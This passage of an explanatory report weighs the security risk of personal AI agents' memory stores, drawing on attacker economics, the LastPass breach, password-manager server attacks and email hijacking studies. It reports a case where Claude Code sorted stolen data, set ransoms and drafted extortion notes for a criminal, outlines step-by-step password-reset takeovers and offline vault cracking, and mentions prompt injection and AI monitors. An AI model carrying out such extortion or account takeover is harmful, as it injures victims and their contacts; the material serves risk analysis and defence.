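The agent might also make each account safer, perhaps by using long random passwords or by refusing to log in on a fake page. If it cuts each account's own risk from 1% to 0.4%, it saves the user $120 a year. The user then gains on average only if q × $25,000 is less than $120, so q must be below 0.48%.

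| Invented case | Expected yearly loss | Chance of any breach in a year | Chance of losing everything at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate accounts at 1% | $200 | 9.6% | Negligible |
| The same, plus a store at 1% | $450 | 10.5% | 1% |
| Accounts at 0.4%, store at 1% | $330 | 4.9% | 1% |
| Accounts at 0.4%, store at 0.48% | $200 | 4.4% | 0.48% |
| Accounts at 0.4%, store at 0.2% | $130 | 4.1% | 0.2% |

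In the fourth row, the user's average loss is the same as with no agent, and bad years are less than half as common, but about one bad year in nine is a disaster. Someone who could absorb a $2,000 loss but not a $25,000 one should want q to be well below 0.48%.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of q for Muse or Dots, which are both less than three months old, so users can't yet do this calculation with real figures.

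### Harm that needs several accounts

Tech Brew (2026) warned in January that an agent keeps all of a user's digital keys in one place and that "one breach could unlock everything". The model represents this concern as the sum of the v's and adds the combined harm to that sum.

A thief with access to a user's calendar, mailbox and contact map can commit a much stronger fraud than a thief with only one of them. Suppose the user has a hospital scan at nine on Thursday. The thief can see from the calendar when the user will be unable to answer the phone, and the contact map may show that the user's sister has lent money before. The thief can then use the mailbox to email her from the user's real address at ten past nine, asking for help with a hospital bill.

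Separate facts can also be combined, such as a person's job (engineer), city (Berlin) and wife's name (Maria). *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and privacy research, calls this "attribute aggregation".

The $5,000 is the least certain number in the model, and part of it falls on people like the sister, who gets none of the agent's help and has no say in the decision. If other people bear $2,000 of it, a user who counts only their own losses will set L at $23,000 and accept a q of up to 0.52%.

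Adding up the v's can also overstate L, because a thief can empty a bank card only once, even if two of the accounts spend from it.

### When an attack pays

The chance q depends partly on whether anyone finds the store worth attacking. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that a thief who wants money can continue only if average takings exceed average cost across both failed and successful attempts. The cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into cash.

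Sending spam to twice as many people costs hardly any more, but an attack that takes effort for each victim quickly gets expensive as the number of victims grows. Herley puts most attacks that use knowledge of the victim in this second group. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account. Finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

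Choosing victims is also hard. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and that the thief needs one success in every 20 attempts to break even. By Herley's calculation, the thief needs to find a trait about 500 times more common among worthwhile victims than among everyone else. Postcodes and job titles rarely come close. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* similarly argues that targeted attacks require value to be visible and concentrated in a few people.

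A stolen memory store makes it much easier for a thief to judge the user's value as a target, because it may record the user's employer, debts, illnesses and family quarrels. The thief gets this information only after the theft, so it is most useful to one who has already stolen many stores and is choosing which to use.

Until recently, a person had to read stolen memory stores to find anything valuable in them. Suppose a thief has 10,000 stolen stores, and one in 200 contains something that would bring in $400. The whole haul could yield $20,000, or an average of $2 per store. If reading a store takes a person 15 minutes and costs $5 in wages, reading them all costs $50,000 and the thief loses money.

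A language model can do the reading for far less. Garimella paid under $10 to have GPT-5 label the memories of 766 people, or at most about 1.3 cents per person. At that rate, sorting 10,000 stores costs about $130, which makes the same haul profitable, not counting the costs of stealing the data and collecting the money. Herley says the cost of such attacks rises with every victim, and it still does here, but by so little that it hardly limits the thief.

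Some labels will be wrong, but these errors matter less to a thief than to a researcher. A thief who wastes one attempt in ten on a bad label loses only about a tenth of what they could have stolen.

### What a model found in Enron's emails

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case that language models change which attacks are profitable. It calculates the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and developing the attack. Criminals have had to choose between attacking many victims in the same way and tailoring attacks to a few. Ordinary ransomware, for example, encrypts every victim's files and demands payment to restore them, because almost everyone wants their files back. Many victims probably have something they would pay more to keep secret, but looking for it by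 hand on a million computers would cost too much.

To test whether a language model could do the searching, the researchers used about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They first looked for passwords. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found more than 600, with over 95% correct. Running the conventional tool on the whole collection cost $1.50, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. The researchers calculated that the extra expense would pay off if a password was worth more than 40 cents to the thief.

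They then looked for secrets that no pattern-matching tool could find. They grouped the emails by employee, gave each group to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked it to describe everyone the employee was writing to. The model correctly identified one trader's spouse, from emails about groceries and errands, and a coworker with whom the trader was having an affair. It had to combine clues from many messages to identify them.

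Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that could reliably find the affair, and running it on the whole Enron collection would have cost several thousand dollars. If that means $3,000 to $6,000, it comes to $20 to $40 per mailbox, at least 1,500 times what Garimella paid per person. Models became cheaper between the two studies, but much of the gap probably comes from the amount of text. The Enron collection has more than 3,000 emails per employee, while Garimella's users had an average of 16 memory entries. A thief who steals memory stores can therefore screen their owners for almost no money and save the expensive reading for the most promising victims.

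The researchers also tested whether a model could use an account after a break-in. On the website of a large international bank, Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked out how to send $500 to an address they had chosen, in 11 clicks and at a cost of about $3. However, a researcher relayed the model's commands by hand, and the real bank requires a second confirmation before it pays a new recipient. The test therefore shows that a model can navigate an unfamiliar banking site, but not that it can steal money through one.

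Carlini and colleagues caution that people emailed passwords far more often in Enron's day, so the counts are a poor guide to a modern mailbox, and the comparison between tools matters more. The affair was a single find, so it gives no success rate. Some of the attacks were still too expensive to use widely in 2025, but the researchers expected prices to keep falling. They noted that GPT-4o mini already found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had at launch, at a hundredth of the price.

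### Criminals who already sort by machine

Three months later, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations and steal data. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. Claude sorted the stolen records, analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom, and wrote notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. It also drew up "profit plans" that included the option of extorting the individuals whose data was in the files, although Anthropic does not say whether the criminal tried this.

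The victims were organisations, which can pay far more than most people. In another case from the same report, a user of a Russian-speaking forum had Claude profile people from their stolen browsing records and rank their interests, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

Some criminal services now include this kind of sorting. BlackFog (2026), a company that sells protection against data theft, examined an infostealer called Bee Stealer that uses AI to write a short profile of each victim from the stolen logs. The profile helps the operator pick out valuable employees and accounts before their login sessions expire. BlackFog's test machine had no saved logins or cookies, and its profile contained nothing useful beyond the country. BlackFog found no evidence that the AI also reads the documents the malware copies. However, Bee Stealer collects data from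 the AI applications Codex and Claude, so a thief could presumably pass that data to another model.

It is harder to say how common this is. The security firm Flashpoint found more than 22 million posts mentioning criminal AI toolkits in the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026), but that figure counts discussion rather than attacks. Price is unlikely to be much of an obstacle, since models built to produce scams and deepfakes rent for as little as $30 a month, according to net.wars' *The Sutton effect*.

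### Why a large loss may be worth little to a thief

Even when sorting is easy, the thief still has to get the money out. Herley points out that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. A mule is useful only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of stolen passwords. Herley cites reports that stolen bank logins sell for a tiny fraction of the account balance, and gives a price of $100 to $180 per thousand infected computers, or 10 to 18 cents each.

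A breach that does a user $25,000 of harm in money, time and distress might therefore bring the thief only a few dollars. This gap lowers q without changing L. It helps protect the user because the thief decides whether to attack based on the takings rather than the harm.

Herley's figures are from the early 2010s, and extortion avoids part of the problem. Someone who pays to keep a secret sends the money deliberately, often in a cryptocurrency, so the thief needs no mule and the bank has nothing to reverse. Memory stores contain much more material for extortion than a list of passwords does. The argument also covers only attackers who want money, as Herley says. A jealous former partner may spend weeks on one person's store without expecting to earn anything.

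### One user's store or everyone's

A thief can reach a store through its owner, for example with malware on a laptop, or through the company that runs the agent. For a single user the two risks add up to q, but a breach at the company can also expose many other users' stores at once.

Suppose ten million people have stores like the invented one above, each with a 1% yearly risk. If thieves break into stores one at a time, about 100,000 people are hit every year. If the whole 1% comes from a break-in at the provider that would open every store, nobody is hit in most years, but about once a century all ten million are. The average loss is $2.5 billion a year in both cases, but in the second case $250 billion is lost at once, more than almost any company or insurer could pay. Banks and police forces would also have to deal with every victim in the same few weeks.

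The provider is a far better target than a single user. If an attacker made an average of $2 from each user's memory store, breaking into one store would not be worth the effort. Ten million stores held by one provider would bring in $20 million, which could pay for a skilled team and months of preparation like that of the Drift intruders. Sorting the stores at Garimella's rate would cost about $130,000.

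But the thieves could not exploit ten million victims as thoroughly as one. They would not find enough mules, and the provider could cancel many of the tokens centrally once it noticed the breach. Most victims would probably lose much less than $25,000, and some might never hear from a thief. The stolen notes would stay usable for years, though, and would get cheaper to search.

Muse's separate virtual machines should help keep a break-in at one user's store from spreading to others. They help less against an intruder who gains control of the systems Meta uses to manage all the machines.

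### The case for keeping it together

Much of what an agent stores was already in one place, because most people's email accounts contain years of correspondence and receive the password-reset links for their other accounts. The Enron test supports this, since the model found the affair in ordinary mail with no agent involved. The assumption that the ten accounts fail independently therefore understated the risk without an agent.

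In the model, this changes how much of L the agent adds. Suppose that 0.6 percentage points of the store's 1% risk come from malware on the user's laptop, which would have taken the mailbox and saved logins even without the agent. In those cases the agent adds only the $5,000 of combined harm, or $30 a year. The other 0.4 points come from attacks that work only because the agent exists, and they add the full $25,000, or $100 a year. The agent therefore adds $130 a year rather than $250. If the thief could have caused most of the combined harm using the mailbox alone, the agent adds even less. The argument doesn't apply to the 0.4 points, which include prompt injection and a break-in at the agent's provider.

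A single store is also easier to watch. A thief who tries ten accounts at ten companies leaves one odd login at each, and no company sees the pattern. An agent's provider can see every request in one place and stop the agent when it starts to behave strangely. *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online* (Tom's Guide) reports that Meta has a second AI watching the agent. Good monitoring lowers L, the average loss, by cutting a breach short. If L fell from $25,000 to $15,000, the break-even value of q would rise from 0.48% to 0.8%.

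Monitoring has to be very fast to do this, because the Drift intruder copied Cloudflare's support cases in about three minutes. Users are also poorly placed to do the monitoring themselves. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, found that prompts asking about specific attributes recovered around 20% more stored memory than users' own memory pages or general questions did. Someone who checks their memory page may therefore underestimate what a thief could get.

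Providers can lower L in other ways. Muse pays through a service that creates a card number for a single purchase, according to Tom's Guide, so a thief who copies the number gets little from it. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* reports that Muse asks for approval before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase. Fast Company Middle East adds that users can let it read their email without letting it send any. These measures limit what a thief can do through the agent, but the notes remain just as revealing.

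The strongest argument for concentration is that a specialist can defend a store better than most people can defend ten accounts. Florencio, Herley and van Oorschot explain in *Password Portfolios and the Finite-Effort User* that giving every account a strong password and never reusing one becomes impossible for a person as the number of accounts grows, but software can do it easily. A large provider can also employ a security team, install updates at once and replace stolen keys centrally. In the model, these advantages lower both p and q. In the last row of the table, with accounts at 0.4% and a store at 0.2%, the user's expected loss falls from $200 to $130.

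Users can get part of this benefit without a personal agent. A password manager can also create and remember strong passwords, and it keeps no notes about their health or family. A large provider is also a more attractive target. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* warns that AI companies and the data their assistants collect will become targets, and expects governments to seek access as well. Herley's limits on thieves do not apply to governments, because governments are not seeking profit, and a provider's technical defences may not help if the law requires it to hand over the data.

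It is also debatable whether today's providers are such good specialists. Kovetz told CBS News that the leading companies had rushed their agents to market without enough security. Muse and Dots are too new to settle the question. Password manager companies have relied on the same argument for much longer, and their record includes the theft of LastPass customers' stored passwords in 2022.

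## What password-manager breaches show

A password manager stores a user's logins in an encrypted file called a vault, which opens with a single master password. Cloud-based managers keep a copy of each vault on the company's servers so the user can open it from any device. LastPass, one such manager, claims 33 million users. *Zero Knowledge (About) Encryption* (Scarlata, Torrisi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which LastPass had about a tenth of the American market. In 2022 an intruder copied backups of about 30 million LastPass vaults, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Trace $35m in Stolen Crypto to LastPass Breach*. Thefts linked to those copies were still happening three years later.

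### How the intruder reached the backups

Most of the known sequence of events comes from *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), in which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined the company £1.2 million.

On 11 August 2022, an automatic alert at LastPass showed that an employee's account was trying commands it had no permission to use. An intruder had taken over a software developer's work laptop and used the developer's login to enter the system where the company writes its code. LastPass never found out how the intruder took over the laptop, partly because the intruder had covered their tracks. The intruder copied 14 of about 200 code repositories. These contained no customer data, but they included an encrypted copy of the key to LastPass's customer backups in Amazon's cloud.

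To use that key, the intruder needed a second key to decrypt it, as well as an Amazon access key. Only four senior engineers had the second key, in their LastPass work vaults, so the company believed the backups were safe. But on 12 August, an intruder broke into the home computer of one of the four, who was running a version of Plex, a media-streaming program, with a known, serious flaw. The intruder installed a keylogger, which records what someone types, and captured the engineer's master password. That password opened the engineer's personal and work vaults, because LastPass encouraged employees to link the two. The intruder got past the second login check with a stolen cookie that marked the device as trusted.

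LastPass replaced its Amazon access keys between 16 and 18 August. On 20 August the intruder exported the contents of the engineer's work vault, presumably including the new access key.

The ICO dates the copying of the backups to between 19 August and 22 September. *LastPass Technologies Canada ULC*, from Alberta's privacy regulator (OIPC), gives a narrower window of 8 to 22 September for five pieces of the database. On 15 September, during the copying, LastPass's chief executive, Karim Toubba, announced that there was no evidence that the August incident had involved customer data or vaults.

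On 15 October, Amazon's monitoring sent a new alert to a mailing list whose members almost all worked at GoTo, a sister company. LastPass's security team did not hear about it for 18 days. On 22 December, LastPass told customers that the intruder had copied their vaults.

### What the thief could read

The stolen vaults had two layers of encryption. The outer layer covered the whole backup, and LastPass managed its key, which the intruder stole. The inner layer covered the usernames, passwords, secure notes and form data in each vault, and only a key made from the user's master password could decrypt it. LastPass never receives master passwords, so the intruder could not steal them from the company.

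Some parts of the vault had no inner layer of encryption, including website addresses, file paths to the installed LastPass software and, in some cases, email addresses (LastPass, 2023). The thief could also read customers' account records, which included names, billing addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. In the UK alone, the ICO counted 1.6 million people whose email addresses the thief could read and 1.2 million whose encrypted vault data the thief had copied.

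The website addresses could help a thief decide which vaults to attack. Herley argued that much of the effort in a targeted attack goes into finding worthwhile victims. A list of each customer's email address and saved websites shows who uses a cryptocurrency exchange. It is unknown whether the LastPass thieves sorted the vaults this way.

### Guessing a master password offline

LastPass creates the vault key on the user's device. When the user types the master password, the app combines it with the user's email address and runs the result through a function called PBKDF2, which applies a hash many thousands of times. A hash is a scrambling step that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The output of PBKDF2 is the key that encrypts the vault. The app then hashes once more and sends only this last value to LastPass, to prove that the user knows the password. LastPass can't work backwards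 from that value to the key.

A thief with a copy of the vault can guess a master password, repeat these steps and see whether the resulting key works. The guessing happens on the thief's own computers, so LastPass cannot block it after ten wrong attempts or demand a second login check. Even if the user later chooses a stronger master password, the old one still opens the stolen copy. The repeated hashing slows every guess, and including the email address means the thief has to attack each vault separately.

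The average time to find the password is:

average time = average number of guesses × iterations per guess ÷ iterations the hardware can do per second

A 40-bit password is one picked at random from 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possibilities, which makes it slightly stronger than eight random lower-case letters. A thief would need about 550 billion guesses on average to find it. If one machine can do 10 billion iterations per second, an assumed round figure, the search takes 275,000 seconds, or about three days, at 5,000 iterations per guess. At 600,000 iterations per guess, it takes 120 times as long, or just over a year. The ratio is the same at any hardware speed.

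| Iterations per guess | 40-bit password, one machine | 40-bit password, 100 machines | 60-bit password, 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3 days | 46 minutes | 91 years |
| 100,100 (LastPass's default in 2022) | 64 days | 15 hours | 1,800 years |
| 600,000 (LastPass's default now) | 382 days | 4 days | 11,000 years |

Increasing the iterations from 5,000 to 600,000 helps less than adding two random lower-case letters to the password, which would make the search 676 times as long. The table also overstates how hard most real passwords are to guess, because people rarely choose them at random and thieves try the likely ones first.

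In its December 2022 notice, LastPass told customers that if they had followed its default settings, guessing their master password would take "millions of years" and they did not need to do anything. That is plausible for a long random password, but a customer who had met the length requirement with a pet's name and a birthday could have been in much more danger. LastPass did suggest that customers who had not followed the defaults consider changing the passwords stored in their vaults. *A year after the disastrous breach LastPass has not improved* (2023) reports that in September 2023 LastPass's website still had only generic advice, with nothing specific about limiting the damage.

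### The cryptocurrency thefts

Some customers had used LastPass to store the seed phrases for their cryptocurrency wallets. A seed phrase is a list of words from which software can recreate a wallet's keys, so anyone who has it can take the money. Owners can't change the phrase as they would a password, so they have to move the money to a new wallet before a thief takes it.

In September 2023, KrebsOnSecurity published the findings of researchers who linked six-figure thefts from dozens of victims to cracked LastPass vaults. They made the link mainly by elimination. The victims had stored their seed phrases in LastPass before the breach, and two researchers, Nick Bax and Taylor Monahan, found that none had experienced the attacks that usually precede such a theft, according to TechSpot. LastPass has a modest market share, so if the breach and the thefts were unrelated, most victims would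 probably have used something else. This reasoning is weaker if the researchers heard mainly from LastPass customers or went looking for them.

In the largest theft, on 30 January 2024, someone took about $150 million in the cryptocurrency XRP, reportedly from Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the payments company Ripple. Protos' *Ripple’s Chris Larsen lost $150M in XRP after LastPass hack* describes a complaint that US authorities filed to recover some of the money. According to the complaint, an associate of Larsen had stored the wallet keys in an online password manager that was breached in August and November 2022, which fits LastPass. The US Secret Service and the FBI believe that the thieves used data from those breaches. *Feds seized $23 million in crypto stolen using keys from LastPass breaches* (Paganini, 2025) reports that investigators traced $23.6 million of the money to several exchanges.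 This is the best-supported link between the breaches and a particular victim, although the complaint sets out what investigators believe, not what a court has found.

Later thefts were smaller. ZachXBT, an independent cryptocurrency investigator, found that thieves took $12.38 million from LastPass users on 16 and 17 December 2024, according to ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach*. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs traced $28 million that the thieves laundered between late 2024 and early 2025, and another $7 million in a wave it detected in September 2025. ZachXBT's figure may overlap with the $28 million, so adding them could count some money twice.

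TRM Labs' *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach* reports that both waves of stolen crypto ended up at Russian exchanges. According to CyberInsider, the company matched the thefts to withdrawals by timing and value. The match is reasonable evidence that the same group laundered the money, but it does not show how the thieves got the keys. TRM thinks it has probably found only a fraction of the losses. Monahan puts the total at "hundreds of millions of dollars", according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Link $150M Cyberheist to 2022 LastPass Hacks* (2025).

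In November 2025 the ICO reported that it had seen no evidence that the thief had read UK customers' vault contents. It counted the lack of evidence of material harm in LastPass's favour when it set the fine. The ICO's finding doesn't contradict the American investigators, because it covers only UK customers. It is also weak evidence that the vaults are safe, because someone who cracks a vault on their own computer leaves no trace at LastPass.

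### If an intruder controls the server

The 2022 intruder only copied data. Scarlata and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and the Università della Svizzera italiana, studied what an intruder could do after taking control of a password manager's servers and sending false information to users' apps. Password-manager companies advertise "zero knowledge encryption", meaning that they can't read the vaults they store. The researchers argue that customers could reasonably expect this to hold even if the server is malicious.

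Researchers found 12 attacks on Bitwarden, 7 on LastPass and 6 on Dashlane, most of which let the intruder recover passwords. The weaknesses came from account recovery, sharing, encrypting each item in the vault separately, and support for older versions of the software. A longer version of the study also covers 1Password and brings the total to 27 attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Password Managers Allow Hackers to View and Change Passwords*.

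One attack on LastPass uses a feature that lets a company's administrators reset an employee's master password. To prepare for a reset, the user's browser extension gets the administrators' public keys from the server and uses them to encrypt the user's vault key. Each administrator can then decrypt it with a matching private key. The extension does not check whose public keys it has received, so an intruder can supply their own, decrypt the vault key and open the whole vault. The attack only requires the user to log in, and it works even on users who do not have the reset feature.

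In another attack, on both Bitwarden and LastPass, the intruder changes the number of iterations. The server sends this number to the app, and the app accepts it. At Bitwarden's default setting, the intruder can cut the total from 600,001 to 2, which makes each guess 300,000 times faster. On the machine assumed above, finding the 40-bit password would take less than two minutes instead of a year.

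A third attack exploits website icons. For each saved login, the app decrypts the website address and asks the server for a matching icon. The intruder can move the encrypted password into the address field, and the app then decrypts the password and sends part or all of it to the server. In Bitwarden, this works only for passwords with certain characters, and only on older items unless the intruder first turns off a newer protection.

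Some of the other attacks are slow. The researchers estimated that one on Dashlane would take more than 126 days. They do not expect intruders to target most users this way, but think people and organisations at higher risk could suffer substantial harm. In *Security through transparency*, Bitwarden says it knows of no password manager that has ever suffered a complete server takeover.

The companies fixed some of the problems and left others:

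- Bitwarden, which counts ten issues rather than twelve, reported that it had fixed or was fixing seven and had accepted three as necessary for its product to work. It now refuses to use fewer than 5,000 iterations, so an intruder can still weaken the protection, but only to the level in the top row of the table.
- LastPass had fixed the icon attack by February 2026 and planned to protect the iteration setting in March, according to Rasmussen (2026), in *Protecting Customers*. Checks on public keys and better protection against tampering were to follow, with no date.
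- Dashlane dropped an old form of encryption in November 2025, which stopped four of the six attacks. Dashlane's *Testing Zero Knowledge Against a Malicious Server* explains that the company accepts one remaining weakness, which could cause items to disappear from a vault, because the same mechanism helps users to recover lost data. It is still looking for a good way to verify public keys when users share passwords.
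- 1Password said the study found no kinds of attack on its product beyond the limitations it had already documented. DePriest and Hall (2026), in *Zero knowledge vs. a malicious server*, also describe a Secret Key that stays on the user's devices and is needed, along with the password, to decrypt the vault. A thief who had only a copied vault could not open it by guessing the password alone.

### The case for password managers

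Scarlata and colleagues note that people often have hundreds of passwords, and a manager spares them from reusing any. If the user has replaced their old passwords, a breach at one website no longer puts their other accounts at risk. The UK Information Commissioner still called password managers "a safe and effective tool" and continued to encourage their use after fining LastPass, according to Briefly's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach*.

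Most LastPass customers probably lost no money. The Larsen theft and the thefts TRM traced total about $185 million, or roughly $7 for each of the more than 25 million users TRM considers at risk. One victim accounts for about four fifths of that total. If the real total were $500 million, the average would still be at most $20. In the earlier model's terms, a breach of the store exposed everyone, but very few people lost anything close to the full amount, L.

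These averages leave out the time customers spent changing passwords and any thefts that nobody has linked to the breach. Stolen cryptocurrency is easier to trace than a fraudster who reads someone's email, so losses other than cryptocurrency may be underrepresented. About 37,500 UK customers deleted their accounts in the year after the announcement, and the ICO thinks many did so because of the breach.

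*MFDPG (2023)* makes the opposing argument that a cloud-based manager may leave some users worse off, because it gathers everyone's passwords in one valuable target. Users can avoid the shared target by storing the vault themselves, but if it is stolen, its safety still depends on the master password. Someone with a weak master password and a large cryptocurrency wallet would have been better off keeping the seed phrase on paper. For an ordinary user with a strong master password, the benefit of unique passwords probably outweighs the added risk.

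### How far the comparison with agents holds

Like LastPass, a personal agent's provider holds a store valuable enough to justify a long and careful attack. It also depends on employees with access to important keys, and an intruder may find it easier to attack them at home than to attack the company's servers. The harm can come long after the breach. The Larsen theft happened 16 months after the intruder copied the vaults, and TRM detected the latest wave after three years. Stolen notes about an illness or a family quarrel could be useful to an attacker for at least as long.

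The main difference is that LastPass doesn't need to be able to read the vault. Its servers store the encrypted file and send it back to the user's device, which decrypts it. An agent has to read its memory to answer an email or decline a meeting, often while its user is asleep, so it needs a key that works without the user. An intruder who stole both an agent provider's backups and their keys might be able to read every user's notes without guessing any passwords. LastPass's vaults would have been similarly exposed if they had only had the outer layer of encryption.

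The inner layer also gave LastPass customers time. Someone who changed their important passwords and moved their cryptocurrency in January 2023 was probably ahead of the thieves, even with a mediocre master password. If an AI agent's notes leaked in readable form, its user would not have that time.

The small share of LastPass customers who lost money is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a similar breach at an agent provider. The thief could read more people's secrets, but a note about someone's health is harder to turn into money than a seed phrase. Saved credentials would be more immediately useful to the thief, until the provider or the user cancelled them.

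## What compromised email accounts show

A mailbox is more like an agent's memory store than a password vault is. It contains years of correspondence and the addresses of most people the user knows, and a thief who logs in can usually read all of it without another password. The thief can also use the mailbox to get into other accounts, because most services let users reset a forgotten password by email.

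### How one mailbox opens other accounts

A thief can use the reset process as follows:

1. The thief logs in to the mailbox and searches for receipts, statements and welcome messages, which show where the user has accounts.
2. On one of those services' login pages, the thief enters the user's email address and clicks "Forgot password?".
3. The service emails a link containing a long random code to that address.
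4. The thief opens the link and chooses a new password, which locks the user out of that account.
5. The thief deletes the service's emails so that the user doesn't see them, and moves on to the next account.

A service that resets passwords by email assumes that only the user can read the user's mail. In *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?*, Thomas, Li and colleagues therefore call the email address a "root of trust" for a person's whole online identity. A second login check can keep a thief who reads the mailbox out of the user's account at the service, unless the service sends the code to the same mailbox. An AI agent with permission to read email can also see reset links, so a thief who controls the agent may not need the mailbox password.

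### What hijackers look for

*Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) uses Google's records from 2011 to 2014 to study criminals who broke into accounts by hand rather than with automated tools. Google saw about nine such hijackings a day per million active users, including some it stopped early. If each one hit a different user, that is about 0.3% of users a year, compared with the 1% assumed for each account in the earlier model.

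To see how quickly hijackers act, the researchers entered 200 fake logins on phishing pages, which imitate a real login page to collect passwords. Hijackers tried 20% of the logins within 30 minutes and 50% within seven hours.

Hijackers spent an average of three minutes in a real account deciding whether it was worth exploiting. They mostly used the search box, usually to look for financial information. The most common search terms were "wire transfer" (14.4%) and "bank" (11.9%), while "password" made up only 0.6%. The researchers think few hijackers searched for passwords because most websites send a reset link rather than the password.

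If an account looked promising, the hijacker spent another 15 to 20 minutes on it. Five hijackers observed briefly by the researchers kept office hours, took lunch together and were mostly inactive at weekends. Spending that long on each account, one person could exploit perhaps 25 in an eight-hour day. Language models that sort stolen mail would remove much of this limit.

### What intruders did in decoy accounts

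Onaolapo, Mariconti and Stringhini (2016), in *What Happens After You Are Pwnd*, studied intruders without using Google's private records. They created 100 Gmail accounts for employees of an invented company and filled each with 200 to 300 of the Enron emails, after changing the names and dates. They then leaked the passwords: 50 on public text-sharing sites, 30 on hacker forums, and 20 by logging in on computers they had infected with malware.

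Over seven months, intruders accessed 90 of the accounts a total of 326 times. In 224 of these accesses, the intruder logged in and did nothing else. In 82, the intruder looked for valuable information, and in 36, changed the password. Intruders sent email from only eight accounts.

The intruders who got the passwords through malware were the most discreet. They never locked the owner out or sent spam, and all but one of their 57 accesses came through Tor. Activity in these accounts jumped about 30 and 100 days after the leak, perhaps because the first thief had sold the passwords. Between the leak and those jumps, an owner would have had little reason to notice anything.

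One intruder used three of the accounts to blackmail people exposed by the leak of customer data from Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. The blackmailer left drafts behind, and later intruders opened them.

Google had turned off its checks for suspicious logins on the decoys, so the 90% figure does not measure how often a thief with a password gets into an ordinary account. Some of the 224 visitors who did nothing may have realised the account was fake, since no new mail was arriving. The researchers could not see what intruders searched for, so they inferred it from the emails the intruders opened. Words such as "payment", "account" and "family" were unusually common in those emails, which fits Google's finding that hijackers look for money.

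### How the harm spreads to contacts

Hijackers in Bursztein and colleagues' study most often exploited an account by asking the owner's contacts for money. In a typical message, the hijacker poses as the owner and claims to have been mugged on holiday and to need a loan to pay the hotel. Of 200 malicious messages the researchers examined, 65% were scams like this and 35% were phishing, which could give the hijacker access to more accounts.

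The researchers then followed 3,000 contacts of hijacked users and 3,000 randomly chosen active users for 60 days. Hijackings were 36 times as common among the contacts. The exact multiple is uncertain, because at Google's overall rate only one or two of the random users would have been hijacked in that time. Some contacts may also have received the same phishing emails as the first victim, for example because they were at the same university. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain unless hijackers were targeting their victims' contacts.

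In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) studied phishing sent from hijacked work accounts. They examined 113 million emails from 92 organisations, all customers of the security company Barracuda, and found 154 hijacked accounts that had sent phishing emails. Of 69 organisations picked at random, 10 (14%) had at least one such attack in seven months. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be between 8% and 25%.

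The hijackers wrote to more than 100,000 people, but they chose most of them crudely:

| Whom the hijacker wrote to | Hijacked accounts |
|---|---|
| Many people with no close link to the account's owner | 63 |
| At least a third of the owner's recent contacts | 44 |
| Colleagues across the owner's organisation | 39 |
| People at other organisations in the same industry | 2 |
| Unclear | 6 |

The messages were also crude. Attackers used details specific to the recipient or organisation in only 7% of the 180 incidents, and addressed recipients by name in only three. Most messages claimed that someone had shared a document or that there was a problem with the recipient's account.

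At least 11% of the hijackers took over another account at the same organisation. The median successful hijacker wrote to 542 colleagues for each new account, and the most efficient wrote to 26. The 154 hijacked accounts led to at least 23 more, or about 0.15 each. At that rate, a typical chain of takeovers would soon end. The real rate is probably higher, because more than half of the recipients were outside the organisation, where the researchers could not see what happened. Their detection method also looked for messages with many recipients, so it could easily miss a hijacker who wrote to just a few people.

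### What email fraud costs now

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses by email as someone the victim works with, such as a manager or supplier, and asks for a payment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, 2026) received 24,768 complaints about it in 2025. Victims lost almost $3.05 billion, mostly by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop. Of the crimes on IC3's list, only investment fraud caused larger losses, at $8.6 billion.

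The average loss was about $123,000 per complaint, though a few very large transfers may account for much of it. The 89,129 extortion complaints involved losses of only $122.5 million, or about $1,400 each. A thief who can convincingly impersonate someone may therefore earn much more than one who threatens to reveal their secrets. This comparison is rough, because people who pay a blackmailer have good reason not to tell the FBI, and many extortion emails are bluffs.

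These figures don't show how much of the loss came from hijacked accounts, because business email compromise also includes fraud sent from lookalike addresses. The FBI's report for 2025 was the first with a section on crime involving AI. A summary by the law firm Adams and Reese, *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, lists 22,364 complaints in which victims said the fraudster had used AI, with losses of $893 million. Some of these were business email compromise. Victims can't always tell whether a message came from an AI, so the count of AI complaints is less reliable than the others.

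### How thieves get in, and what a second check prevents

From March 2016 to March 2017, Thomas and colleagues collected stolen passwords from criminal forums, phishing kits (ready-made fake login pages) and keyloggers. They compared these with the victims' Google passwords and measured how often hijackers got in.

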